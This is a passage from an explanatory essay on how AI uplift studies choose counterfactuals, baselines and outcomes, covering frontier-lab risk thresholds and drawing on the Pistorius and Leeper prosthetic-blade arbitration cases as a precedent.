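# Measuring how much AI improves human performance when the baseline is disputed

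## What an uplift measurement compares, and why sport is a useful precedent

Uplift is the change in human performance that access to an AI system causes, relative to a stated alternative. It can be zero or negative. A software firm may want to know whether its programmers finish sooner with an AI assistant, and a government may want to know whether a person with little training could now carry out an attack they couldn't have carried out before. Both need to compare two performances, only one of which takes place. Researchers who watch a programmer repair a fault with the AI system cannot also watch the same programmer repair it, at the same moment, without the system. The performance they cannot observe, called the counterfactual, is what the same person or group would have achieved under the alternative condition.

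The statistician Paul Holland gave the standard account of this difficulty, building on work by Donald Rubin. In the notation of Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, slightly adapted, every person has two potential outcomes. Y(with) is the result that person would get with the AI system, and Y(without) is the result the same person would get under the alternative. The uplift for that person is

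Y(with) − Y(without)

and since nobody can observe both terms for one person, nobody can observe the difference. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Sometimes we can get around this problem by assuming that nothing would have changed without the intervention. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on is sure they caused the light, because lamps don't usually turn themselves on. As Holland remarks, they would lose that confidence if the lamp had been flickering all evening. The assumption is rarely safe for people at work. A programmer who has fixed a bug once will fix it faster the second time, whatever tools they use. So most uplift studies estimate the average effect over many people instead of the effect on one person. The average is a different quantity, but it is easier to estimate.

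### The arithmetic

An invented example shows what information the average includes and leaves out. Eight programmers each have to fix the same bug, and we know how long each would take with AI and without it, which we could never know in practice.

| Programmer | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| C | 70 | 50 | −20 |
| D | 80 | 55 | −25 |
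| E | 90 | 70 | −20 |
| F | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| G | 120 | 90 | −30 |
| H | 150 | 120 | −30 |
| Average | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

Less time is better, so a negative change in time is a positive uplift. On average, the AI system shortens the task by 15 minutes, or about 17%, although it slows B and F down.

Suppose the employer cares only whether the repair takes an hour or less. Two of the eight people (A and B) manage it without AI, and four manage it with AI. The success rate rises from 25% to 50%, an increase of 25 percentage points, or a ratio of 2. We could accurately summarize the table by saying either that AI doubles the number of people who succeed or that it saves about a sixth of the time. If the limit were two hours, seven would succeed without AI and all eight with it, and the ratio would fall to 1.14.

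*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a glossary of the field's terms, calls differences additive measures and ratios multiplicative ones. Neither is the correct one, but they can mislead in different ways. A ratio conceals how rare the outcome is. A move from one success in 10,000 attempts to two is also a doubling, but it is a rise of only 0.01 percentage points. Differences are also convenient because the average of the eight individual changes equals the change in the average, so anyone who can estimate the two averages can subtract to get the average uplift. This does not work for ratios. In the table, the average time with AI divided by the average time without it is 0.829, while the average of the eight individual ratios is 0.835. The gap is tiny here but can be large in other cases, which is why *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* cautions that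 the choice of measure affects whether one may read a summary of individual effects as the effect on the population.

### What randomisation adds

In a real study each programmer works under only one condition, so half the cells in the table stay empty, and the result depends on which half. Suppose the firm lets people choose, and the four slowest, E to H, take the AI system because they feel they need it. They average 97.5 minutes, while the four fastest, working without it, average 60. The AI system appears to add 37.5 minutes, even though it saved its users an average of 17.5 minutes each.

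A randomised controlled trial, a study that assigns people or tasks to conditions by chance, removes this bias. There are 70 ways to pick four programmers out of eight. If the researcher draws the names by lot, each of the 70 is equally likely, and the difference between the two groups, averaged over all 70 draws, is exactly −15 minutes. *Evaluation of randomized controlled trials*, a tutorial for mental health researchers, uses the same logic in an example with eight patients. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* explains that chance assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. This is the main advantage of chance assignment over matching people by hand on age or experience.

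That is true only on average, so a random draw could still pick E to H, and the trial would then mislead as badly as self-selection did. Larger samples make this rare, but uplift studies are often not large. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers about 16 such studies, all but one of them randomised trials comparing a group that had a language model with a group that did not. The samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

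A trial of this sort also estimates the effect of being offered the AI system, because participants who ignore it still count in the group that had access. That estimate is useful to a firm deciding whether to buy licences, but less useful to someone who wants to know what a determined user could do.

### Control groups and baselines

Researchers measuring uplift have to choose what people in the "without AI" condition can use. Holland argues that a cause has an effect only relative to another cause, and people working without AI always have some other way of working. One researcher who spoke to Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Some studies allow the control group, who work without the AI system under test, only basic internet search. Others give them human experts to consult or different software. The result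 measures uplift only over what the control group had.

A baseline is the reference point against which someone states the size of an uplift, usually in order to compare it with another study or with a limit. It may have no connection with any study's control group. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document that says when the company must add safeguards to a model, contains a clear case. One of its thresholds concerns help to "novice" actors, people with a basic relevant technical background, in creating known biological or chemical threats. The help counts if it is meaningful relative to unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A trial run today can block websites, but it can hardly restore the search engines of 2021 or the habits of the people who used them. In practice its control group works with something more recent, and the two quantities come apart:

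uplift over the baseline = uplift over the control group + (control group − baseline)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of participants succeed at some task with the AI system and 30% of the control group succeed with present-day tools, while 15% would have succeeded with the tools of 2021. The trial reports an uplift of 10 percentage points, but the uplift against the 2021 baseline is 25 points. The other 15 points come from the improvement in tools since 2021, which the trial doesn't measure and somebody has to estimate by other means. The same framework measures AI's contribution to OpenAI's own research against a different baseline, what its researchers could do in 2024, so a single company can use several baselines at once.

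Confusingly, researchers also use "baseline" for a measurement of the participants before they get the AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for such trials, warns in its glossary that this measurement cannot replace a randomised control group. People improve with practice, get tired and have bad days, and in a before-and-after comparison all of these changes look like effects of the AI.

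### Two uses, and an awkward word

People commission these measurements for two different purposes. The older and more familiar one is to measure productivity, such as whether programmers, lawyers or customer-service staff work faster or better with AI. An average is usually enough for this, because an employer can total the gains and losses across its workforce, and a firm that finds a small positive average can buy the tool without caring much which employees benefit.

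The other purpose is to decide whether a model is dangerous, meaning whether a novice could do harm with it that they otherwise could not. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with researchers were at least partly about worst-case misuse by an attacker, and biology was the most common subject. Developers and regulators can use the results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which they have said that stronger safeguards are required. For example, a model that reaches OpenAI's novice threshold needs robust safeguards against misuse before the company releases it. These thresholds are still in use. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, treated all three models in that family as over the "High" threshold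 in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity.

For this second purpose, an average is a much weaker guide. If the typical participant fails both with and without the AI system, the average uplift is close to zero even if a few people went from failure to success. One of the interviewed researchers also raised the question of timing. A trial measures how well people use an AI system now, but a safety team often wants to know how well they will use it once the model has been out for a few years and they have had practice.

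Several researchers dislike the word "uplift". Paskov and colleagues call it a misnomer because some of the studies that carry the label find no improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* adds that a word that presupposes improvement can bias how people design, analyse and report a study. It recommends "treatment effect", which doesn't imply a direction. It also notes that organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. The research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute has used it for help to bad actors in carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has sometimes used it for one model's improvement over the last, with no human in the comparison.

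The complaint about bias seems right, though it is hard to quantify. But governments and developers already use "uplift", and a different word would not tell readers what the comparison was. The more useful remedy in the same guidelines is a template for reporting results, which requires writers to state the population, the task, the kind of access, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the period, and the counterfactual. Someone who cannot put an uplift figure in that form is probably claiming more than the study found.

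### Two runners

Athletics had to settle a comparison of this kind before any AI developer did. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) hears appeals against the decisions of sports federations. Two of its cases involved runners who had lost both legs below the knee and raced on running-specific prostheses, which are carbon-fibre blades that store and return energy but have no motor. In each case, against the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF), now World Athletics, the court had to decide whether the blades gave the runner an advantage over athletes on their own legs.

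The first case involved Oscar Pistorius, a South African 400-metre runner. The IAAF barred him after commissioning laboratory tests of his sprinting and oxygen intake (McArdle, 2016). He appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport and won on 16 May 2008 (*2008/A/1480*, 2008). The ruling let him race against able-bodied athletes on the blades he used at the time, and he ran the 400 metres at the 2012 London Olympics (Littleton Chambers, *Prosthetics post Pistorius*).

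Blake Leeper, an American who also specialises in the 400 metres, ran the distance in 44.42 seconds in Prague in June 2018, almost half a second inside the qualifying time for the next Olympics. The IAAF refused to approve his blades in February 2020. That October, the Court of Arbitration for Sport struck down the part of the IAAF's rule on the burden of proof, but still barred him from using those particular blades at the Olympic Games or in World Athletics Series competitions (*Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations*). The panel said explicitly that it was not deciding whether disabled athletes in general should compete against able-bodied ones.

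### How far the comparison with sport goes

The main thing the blade cases share with uplift studies is a dispute about what "without" means. The rule in Leeper's case compared the runner with "an athlete not using such aid" but didn't specify which athlete. The panel had to choose a comparator, the real or hypothetical performer with whom one compares the assisted one. It chose a hypothetical Leeper born with intact legs, whose running nobody had ever timed. A company that asks how its staff would work today if AI had never arrived is in a similar position, as is anyone who has to compare a 2026 model with the tools of 2021.

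The tribunals also had to rule on partial and contested evidence, and they could not put the decision off because an athlete has few peak years. The IAAF's refusal stood in the meantime, so delaying a ruling until the science matured would in effect have meant ruling against the runner. AI developers face a similar problem at each release, because waiting for a better trial means holding the model back, which is also a decision.

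A more practical reason to read the awards is that arbitrators have to explain their decisions. The Leeper award has more than a hundred pages setting out what each side argued and which evidence persuaded the panel. Uplift studies are often much less open. Paskov and colleagues covered 16 studies, and the teams behind three of them did not expect to publish at all, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that it is often hard to tell from a developer's published summary whether participants had a day or a week for the task.

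The comparison fails in some important places, though. Sport judges fairness between rivals. If every runner in a race had identical blades, the complaint about advantage would largely disappear. With a dangerous capability, handing the same help to everyone is the worst case. What matters there is absolute risk, and the relevant sum looks roughly like this:

extra successes = number of people who try × rise in each one's chance of success

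No tribunal in a case about a runner has had to reason about rare successes among an unknown number of attempts. If 10,000 people tried something terrible and an AI system raised each person's chance of success from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, the expected number of successes would rise from one to three. A trial of 110 people would almost certainly record no success in either group. Nobody knows how many people would try, and that number might itself grow once people hear that help is available.

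CAS also had to assess only one athlete, Leeper, and one device, and scientists had measured him on a treadmill. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit the people they worry about, so they recruit students or professionals as stand-ins and hope that incentives and a realistic task will make up for the difference in motive. AI models can also change over time, unlike a running blade. One of the interviewed researchers saw a model begin to refuse requests it had earlier carried out, although its name had not changed.

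In one respect, the arbitrators had a harder job than researchers studying AI. They needed the effect on a single person, which Holland's problem makes impossible to observe, and a randomised trial could not have helped because no one can randomly assign whether a runner is born with legs. Researchers can usually withhold an AI system from half their participants and compare the two groups. The awards are therefore most instructive for AI studies where a good trial isn't possible.

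## Choosing what "without AI" means

The rule in Blake Leeper's case banned any mechanical aid unless the athlete could show that it gave him no "overall competitive advantage" over an athlete without one. Because the rule didn't specify that other athlete, the Court of Arbitration for Sport panel had to choose a comparator before it could interpret any measurements. A researcher planning an uplift study must also choose a comparator, and that choice can change the result more than anything that happens during the trial.

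### The panel's choice

Leeper's lawyers argued that the rule, read plainly, required comparing Leeper with an able-bodied athlete. When the panel asked which athlete, counsel said the comparison should be with the people he would race, "other elite athletes". The panel then asked whether this meant a runner on blades had no advantage unless he beat all of them. Counsel did not answer directly, and said that one would have to look closely at the different elements of running.

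The IAAF wanted to compare how Leeper ran on blades with how he would have run on intact legs. It admitted that this comparison fit the wording of its own rule poorly, but argued that the rule was meant to stop aids that do more than make up for a disability, and that no other reading served that purpose.

The panel considered what would happen if officials applied each possible comparator. If they compared every applicant with the world's fastest 400-metre runner, anyone else could use any device and pass, provided he stayed slower than the champion. A mediocre runner could therefore use a mechanical aid to take several seconds off his time.

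Comparing Leeper on blades with Leeper on his stumps has the opposite fault. Any amputee would do better on blades than on stumps, so officials would have to exclude every amputee, including those too slow to be competitive. The panel called both comparisons "illogical, arbitrary and absurd".

Comparing Leeper with another athlete, real or hypothetical, who is able-bodied seemed more reasonable to the panel, but it didn't know how to choose one. Whether Leeper had an advantage would depend on how fast a runner officials picked. The comparison would be arbitrary without a principled and consistent way of choosing, and the panel could neither find one in the rule nor think of one itself.

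The panel therefore decided to compare Leeper's performance with how he would have run the same event if he had been born with intact legs. Under this test, blades give him an advantage only if they do more than make up for his missing legs. The panel had said it would read ambiguous wording against the IAAF, which had drafted it, but it adopted the IAAF's reading here because it thought no other reading was workable.

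Leeper's obvious objection was that nobody can know how he would have run on legs he never had. The panel did not answer this directly, but it remarked that Alena Grabowski, whose study Leeper had submitted in support of his application, had tried to make this very comparison. The objection is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the time he would have run, which scientists can only model. It is a weaker reason to choose another comparator, because being easier to measure doesn't make a quantity more relevant.

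### How far the panel's reasons carry over

The argument against comparing with the champion applies almost unchanged to AI. Developers often compare a model's score with that of human experts, which can be informative about the model. But a novice who goes from hopeless to competent with an AI system has gained a great deal, even if a professional would still do better. Developers also sometimes describe a model as above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

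The argument against a no-aid baseline mostly applies here too. Nearly any useful tool improves on having none, so a study that gives the control group only pencil and paper will find uplift from an AI system, but it would also have found some from access to a library.

The panel's objection to using a different athlete does not apply to a randomised trial. The control group consists of different people, but they are chosen at random, which is the principled and consistent basis that the panel could not find. The objection still applies to comparisons without random assignment. A firm that compares this year's staff, who have AI, with last year's staff or a competitor's has chosen its comparison group by convenience.

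The panel's comparator is harder to apply to AI because it removes both the blades and the disability. There are a few close parallels. The panel's test works well, for example, when an exam board must decide whether an AI system would do more than offset a candidate's dyslexia. Most uplift studies involve no disability to remove, so the nearest equivalent is the same person with the tools they would otherwise have had.

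Taking AI away from people who are used to working with it can exaggerate the uplift. Suppose a programmer has worked with an AI assistant for two years and has let some older habits lapse. If a researcher removes the assistant for an afternoon, the programmer may do worse than if they had never used one.

The panel's method carries over best. The panel found the wording ambiguous, identified the rule's purpose, and chose the comparator that served it. But the athletics rule had only one purpose, and people use an uplift figure for several. A result from a biology trial may be used in a release decision, a government's estimate of national risk, and an argument about whether AI companies are exaggerating. These uses need different baselines, so looking for a single correct one isn't much use.

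### The candidates

Researchers can choose from at least six plausible meanings of "without AI". In the table below, an open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy.

| What people have in the comparison | Decision it serves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Whether people could still do the job, or pass the exam, unaided | Credits AI with help that any book would give |
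| Internet search without AI | Whether AI adds to what people could already look up | Less and less like the way anyone works |
| The internet of a fixed past year | Whether total risk has grown since that year | Nobody can recreate it |
| Today's search, AI answers included | Whether a new system changes much for an ordinary user | Contains AI, and changes without notice |
| An older or open-weight model | Whether to upgrade, or whether one more release adds risk | Leaves out whatever the earlier models added |
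| A human expert's help | Whether AI can replace an adviser | Most people have no expert to call |

Until recently, researchers could treat internet search as a "no AI" baseline. McCaslin and colleagues quote a definition of human uplift studies in which the comparison is with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". But search engines now put AI-written answers above the links, so a control group using an ordinary search engine may read a language model's summary even if nobody cheats. The status quo and AI-free search are now different baselines. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that some of a control group's tools may be technology that "used to be called AI but now it's no longer AI".

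A researcher can switch off the search engine's AI answers or leave them on. Switching them off measures what AI adds to older methods and makes the result easier to compare with earlier studies. If they stay on, the study measures what one particular model adds to the AI that everybody already has. The second figure is usually more useful to an employer considering buying licences, since staff will keep using a search engine whatever the employer decides. If the write-up mentions only "internet access", the reader has to guess which of the two the study measured.

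Help from a human expert is the right comparison for a hospital choosing between an AI system and another consultant, but it can be badly misleading for dangerous capabilities, even though such a demanding baseline seems cautious. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document about how the company meets its legal obligations, gives examples of what a model does at the middle of three tiers of chemical and biological risk. One is providing information similar to what a person would get by talking directly to specialists. If a trial compared novices using such a model with novices helped by a specialist, the two groups might do equally well, and the trial would show no uplift. Yet a novice with bad intentions usually can't hire a specialist, so the model would make a very large difference to that person.

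Whether another developer's model belongs in the baseline depends partly on whether it will remain available. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can withdraw it, add safeguards or ban a user. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, it generally cannot get them back. An open-weight model is therefore a more stable baseline than a competitor's chatbot, which may be gone in six months. If a hosted model reliably refuses dangerous requests, we can infer little from its existence about what an attacker can already do, however capable the underlying model is.

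Several of the researchers who spoke to Paskov and colleagues wanted the field to agree on standard bundles of tools for common settings, such as academic research or professional services, so that studies of the same kind would share a control condition. They also wanted each study to describe the technology or way of working that AI displaces. McCaslin and colleagues, whose standard mainly covers automated tests, similarly ask developers to describe the human baseline, including who the people were and how the testers drew out their best performance, or to explain why there isn't one and offer another point of comparison. Describing a baseline doesn't settle which one to use, but a developer who has to report the choice will find it harder to pick a flattering one.

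### The wording now in force

The 2021 baseline in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework is still in force. The company's Frontier Governance Framework, a legal compliance document written with California's and the EU's rules in mind, repeats it almost word for word. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) included a promise to develop the Preparedness Framework further, but no new baseline. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing framework to Astra, the first model to reach the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) used the same High and Critical levels.

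The 2025 framework does not explain why it uses 2021, but another passage suggests a reason. To decide which dangers to track, OpenAI asks whether an outcome is "net new", meaning that people cannot currently bring it about with existing tools, "e.g., available as of 2021", and without frontier AI. So 2021 seems to stand for the world before capable AI systems were widely available. The passage is slightly muddled, because the tools available when OpenAI wrote it already differed from those available in 2021.

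The tiers in the newer document are similarly muddled. A model belongs in the lowest chemical and biological tier if it offers only minimal advantage over public information or search engines, with no year specified. It belongs in the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools of 2021. Search engines have improved since then, so a model could fit both descriptions if it adds little to a 2026 search engine but much more to a 2021 one. Presumably OpenAI would apply the higher tier.

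In cybersecurity, the 2025 framework's High threshold covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" to larger-scale attacks, again without specifying a year. Read literally, this baseline moves, because as other AI systems remove bottlenecks, fewer remain for the next model to remove. In AI research, one way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to let the company make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

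Developers' policies vary a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a group that evaluates AI models, describes each policy as taking its own approach despite the shared elements. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, compared models with non-AI sources such as search engines and textbooks, but didn't date that baseline. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved its highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, a standard that is hard to meet once a competitor's model offers the same help. In the same month, Google DeepMind set a threshold at a substantial increase in a poorly resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties, also without dating the baseline. Companies often revise these documents, but these versions show how much a single adverb or a missing year can alter the comparison.

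Legislators have the same choice. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to fit the California and EU rules, and the risks it covers include a model "materially contribut[ing]" to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A model can contribute a lot to an attack even if its uplift over the alternative is zero. For example, an attacker might rely heavily on one model but would have got identical help from another if the first had not existed.

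California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, deals with part of this problem by excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that people can already get publicly, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (the general-purpose kind of model that underlies chatbots). This baseline can change over time, since a newly published textbook would count, but a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to another company's chatbot. The exception seems a sensible compromise, although it covers only information, and much of the help a modern AI system gives consists of spotting mistakes and doing the work.

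### The argument from marginal risk

Many developers would prefer to compare a new model with what is already available. They argue that if people can already download a capable model, withholding a slightly better one prevents only the harm that the improvement would have caused. This marginal-risk argument is correct for the narrow question of whether one more release makes things worse.

The measured benefit of a new AI model can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose that 5% of novices complete a difficult laboratory task using the internet of several years ago, 14% using a free open-weight model, and 18% using a company's new model.

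| Comparison | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| New model against the old internet | 3.6 | 13 points |
| New model against the open model | 1.3 | 4 points |
| Open model against the old internet | 2.8 | 9 points |

The company could truthfully announce that its model multiplies success by 3.6 compared with the old internet, or that it raises success by a little under a third compared with the open model. If 1,000 people attempted something similar with ill intent, 180 would succeed with the new model and 140 with the open one. Withholding the new model would therefore prevent 40 successes, not the 130 that a comparison with the old internet implies.

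That calculation assumes that everyone who would have used the new model would switch to the open one. Some wouldn't, because they might not know it exists, lack the hardware, or not bother to set it up. If half of them would have fallen back on plain search at the old rate, the success rate without the new model would be halfway between 5% and 14%, or 9.5%, and the new model would add 8.5 points. That is more than twice the 4 points the company would get by assuming everyone uses the best tool available. A marginal-risk argument therefore needs evidence about what people would actually use, and such evidence is much scarcer than lists of available models.

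The choice of baseline also determines how large a study must be. A trial needs roughly 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 18% at the conventional 5% significance level. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 18%, it needs about 1,300 in each. A company that chooses the open model as its control and runs a trial of ordinary size, about 110 people in all, will probably find no significant difference, even if the 4-point rise is real.

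OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a version of this argument. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews releases, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

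So OpenAI uses two baselines at different stages. It judges how capable a model is in biology against the tools available in 2021, and then judges how much protection the model needs partly against what is available now. This seems better than using either baseline for everything, because a competitor's release can't make OpenAI's model look less capable, but OpenAI can still take that release into account when deciding on protections.

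The condition of staying more protective than a careless rival is easy to meet if the rival is very careless. "Overall risk" also needs a starting point. If the committee measures the increase from the day before each decision, it could approve a long run of small increases without ever recording a large one.

### When the baseline moves

The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that it compares each release only with what was already available, so it misses the accumulated increase. If the success rate starts at 5% and five successive releases each raise it by a fifth, it ends at about 12.4%.

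| Release | Success rate | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | | |
| 1 | 6.0% | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 7.2% | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 8.6% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 10.4% | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 12.4% | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |

If each of n releases multiplies success by 1 + g, together they multiply it by (1 + g)ⁿ, which here is 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. Each developer can correctly say that its model adds little to what was already available. If the releases come from five different companies, nobody is responsible for the total. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the fable of the frog that fails to notice the water heating up.

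The problem is worse because small increases are hard to detect statistically. To have the same 80% chance as before of detecting the first step, from 5% to 6%, a trial would need about 8,200 people in each group. Five trials of realistic size would probably all find no significant uplift, and a reader could reasonably but wrongly conclude that nothing had changed. A trial that compared the fifth model with the starting point would need only about 220 people in each group to detect the whole increase.

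A fixed baseline solves this problem but creates others. In the earlier example, a free open model takes novices to 14%. If a company then develops a weaker model that takes them to 12%, its uplift over the old internet is 2.4 times. That may look alarming, but anyone who wanted to do harm could already do better with the free model. Withholding the weaker model would deprive legitimate users of some benefit and protect hardly anyone.

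As the reference year recedes, this will happen more often, until nearly every new model is over the threshold and the threshold no longer helps to distinguish them. OpenAI may be getting close to that point in biology. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that both of the November models are over the High threshold, as the GPT-5.6 models were. The next threshold up in OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't use 2021 or any other baseline year that would need updating, because it is defined by what a model can do, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

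A release decision should depend on the uplift over what people would otherwise use, with some evidence about what that is. The total uplift since a fixed date is more useful for judging whether society needs stronger defences than it had a few years ago. A developer should publish both figures, because either one alone can hide what the other shows. If a headline has room for only one, the total since a fixed date is probably safer for dangerous capabilities, because people are likely to notice when a fixed baseline has become absurdly old, whereas a moving one still looks reasonable at every step.

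Open-weight models offer a partial way to keep a fixed reference without recreating the internet of 2021. Researchers could archive one today, since the file won't change, and give it to one group of participants in every later study. A second group would use the best alternative available at the time, and a third would use the new model. Each study would then measure how much the new model improves performance over both the best alternative and the archived model.

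The participants would still change, however. A researcher pointed out to Paskov and colleagues that even the same people, tested six months later, would be more used to working with language models. They would get more out of the archived model than its first users did. The control group's results would then gradually rise even though its software stayed the same, and the study would understate the progress made since the archived model was new.

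## Choosing the outcome: parts of a task or the whole

After choosing a comparator, researchers have to decide which outcome to compare. They can time a whole 400-metre race, or measure how a runner's leg behaves during a single stride. With AI, they can check whether people finish a job, or whether they can answer questions about it. Part of a task is usually easier to measure than the whole, but an advantage in one part may not be an advantage overall. Oscar Pistorius's case depended largely on this distinction.

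### The Cologne and Houston tests

In November 2007, at the IAAF's request, Gert-Peter Brueggemann's team at the German Sport University in Cologne tested Pistorius alongside five sprinters with intact legs. Potthast and Brueggemann's *Comparison of Sprinting Mechanics of the Double Transtibial Amputee Oscar Pistorius* lists best 400-metre times of 46.5 to 49.26 seconds for the five controls and a time of 46.3 for Pistorius. All six sprinted along an indoor track about 70 metres long, where plates in the floor recorded the force of their steps and 12 infrared cameras tracked their legs. The team also measured oxygen intake over a simulated 400-metre race.

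Pistorius used about 25% less oxygen than the controls. His blades returned 90% to 95% of the energy they stored on landing, while the controls' ankles returned 40% to 45%. The IAAF concluded that he was running with less effort than his rivals.

Neither figure settles whether blades make a runner faster. A blade can return only the energy that the runner puts into it, whereas muscles can add more. The comparison with the ankle also leaves out the knee, which did about half as much work as the ankle in the controls and hardly any in Pistorius. Sprinters get much of their energy from processes that don't need oxygen at the time, and *The fastest runner on artificial legs* (Weyand, Bundle and colleagues, 2009) points out that nobody has found a valid way to measure that part. So a runner could take up less oxygen over 400 metres without using less energy.

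A more basic problem was that the IAAF had told the Cologne team to leave out the start and the acceleration phase. Pistorius started slowly, but he ran the second half of a race faster while able-bodied runners slowed down. The sprint tests therefore covered the part of the race where he was likely to look best.

For his appeal, seven other scientists tested Pistorius in Houston in February and March 2008. They included Peter Weyand, Matthew Bundle, Rodger Kram and Alena Grabowski, who later worked on Blake Leeper's application. Pistorius's lawyers paid for travel, but the scientists took no fee and kept the right to publish.

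The team first measured how much oxygen Pistorius used at steady speeds of up to 4.1 metres per second, less than half his race pace, and reported no metabolic advantage. That conclusion depends heavily on which runners he is compared with. He used 3.8% less oxygen per kilometre than the average elite distance runner, but 17% less than four 400-metre specialists with similar best times. The team had decided in advance to call him different only if he was at least two standard deviations from the average. Among elite distance runners, two standard deviations is about 10%, so a runner could use 9% less oxygen than average and still count as similar.

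The team also tested whether blades, which don't tire, let Pistorius hold his speed for longer. Earlier research on runners with intact legs had produced a formula for the fastest speed a person can keep up for t seconds:

speed(t) = aerobic speed + (top speed − aerobic speed) × e^(−0.013t)

Aerobic speed is the slowest speed at which someone's oxygen uptake reaches its maximum. Pistorius had an aerobic speed of 5.0 metres per second and a top speed of 10.8, so the formula predicts that he could hold about 6.8 for 89.5 seconds. He managed 6.6. Over six trials, his speeds were within 2.2% of the predictions on average, which suggests he tired at the normal rate.

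In these trials, the runners lowered themselves onto a treadmill belt already moving at full speed. Weyand and colleagues did this to separate endurance from starting ability, so neither laboratory tested the start of a race.

### An overall net advantage

The IAAF's rule at the time banned any device with springs, wheels or other elements that gave its user an advantage over an athlete without it. The IAAF argued that a benefit in any part of the race was enough, even if the device hindered the runner in other parts. The Court of Arbitration for Sport rejected this in May 2008, reasoning that a runner whose device hinders him more than it helps is at a disadvantage to his rivals. The IAAF therefore had to show an overall net advantage, meaning that the device's advantages outweighed its disadvantages over the whole event.

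The IAAF had therefore asked Brueggemann the wrong question. It had asked him about running at top speed, not whether the blades helped or hindered Pistorius over the whole 400 metres, which even accurate measurements at top speed might not show.

Potthast and Brueggemann later wrote that the court had overruled the IAAF "essentially due to juristic reasons". This is fair in a sense, because the panel was interpreting a rule, but its interpretation determined which experiment was relevant. Researchers make the same kind of decision when they choose an endpoint, the outcome they name in advance as a trial's measure of success.

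Some scientists disliked the test. Kram, Grabowski and colleagues (2010), in *Last Word on Point:Counterpoint*, mention a commentator who considered "net advantage" an unscientific term. They replied that blade runners' probable disadvantage in acceleration still deserved measuring. For a race, at least, we can define the term precisely, because every gain and loss converts into seconds:

net effect = sum over all phases of (time on blades − time on intact legs)

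A negative total is a net advantage. The difficulty is that nobody can observe the second time in the brackets.

Converting to seconds also shows how much a large percentage matters to the whole race. *Sprinting with prosthetic versus biological legs* (Beck, Taboga and Grabowski, 2022) found that Leeper took 4.13 seconds to cover the first 20 metres, 40% longer than elite sprinters. He lost about 1.2 seconds, which is under 3% of his 44.42-second race. That is a lot in elite athletics, but a moderate gain over the other 380 metres could cancel it.

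### Two readings of the same data

In November 2009, two of the Houston scientists, Weyand and Bundle, announced that the blades took "10 seconds or more" off Pistorius's 400-metre time (Medical Xpress, *Oscar Pistorius' artificial limbs give him clear, major advantage for sprint running*, 2009). Their five co-authors disagreed, arguing that there wasn't enough evidence to say that blades were better than biological legs (Kram, Grabowski and colleagues, 2010).

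Both sides relied on the treadmill data they had collected together. Pistorius had the same top speed as the average of four sprinters with intact legs, but he swung each leg forward in 0.284 seconds, compared with 0.359 for the others. He also kept each foot on the ground 14% longer and pushed down with an average force of 1.84 times his body weight, compared with 2.30 for the others.

Weyand and Bundle thought light, springy blades explained the quick swing and the long contact with the ground. To estimate the benefit, they recalculated Pistorius's top speed using the swing time of an intact leg and a typical contact length (the distance the body travels while one foot is on the ground). Top speed is roughly force × contact length × steps per second, with force in multiples of body weight. The endurance formula then converts top speed into a 400-metre time. The last row of this table adds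 an illustrative case in which his force also changes.

| | Force | Contact length | Steps per second | Top speed | 400 m from a running start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
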